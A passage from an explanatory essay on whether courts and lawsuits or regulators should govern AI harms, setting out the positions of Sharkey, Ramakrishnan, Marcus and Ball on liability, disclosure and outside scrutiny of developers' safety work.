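Sharkey stresses the opposite effect, that lawsuits bring out information. She gives the example of medicines, where some side effects appear only after millions of people have taken a drug, and the threat of being sued gives its maker a reason to keep watching for them and report them. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she argues that liability is especially useful for bringing out information during the transition to a new system of regulation. She and Abraham discussed the choice between courts and regulators in *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*, a podcast recorded in November 2026.

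Both effects are plausible, and they happen at different times. Before a lawsuit, the threat of liability can discourage a company from writing down its concerns. Once a lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, the company has to hand over what it did write down. Ramakrishnan cites a study of car recalls that supports Sharkey, because it found that private lawsuits helped start investigations. But drug and car makers also answer to regulators who can demand tests and reports, so their record does not show that lawsuits alone would get the same information from AI companies.

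Legislators could make it more expensive for a developer to be ignorant of a risk than to know about it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that causes an injury and either failed to investigate and disclose it or never hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, the directors of such a company might have to pay personally. But he doubts that any form of liability would be enough, and he wants the law to require developers to let outsiders check their work before anyone gets hurt.

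This is a change from September 2024, when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are appearing. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, also wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, and objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that outsiders should examine developers' safety work. Ball would protect developers from misuse claims if they accept this scrutiny, whereas Ramakrishnan would make it compulsory and let victims sue.
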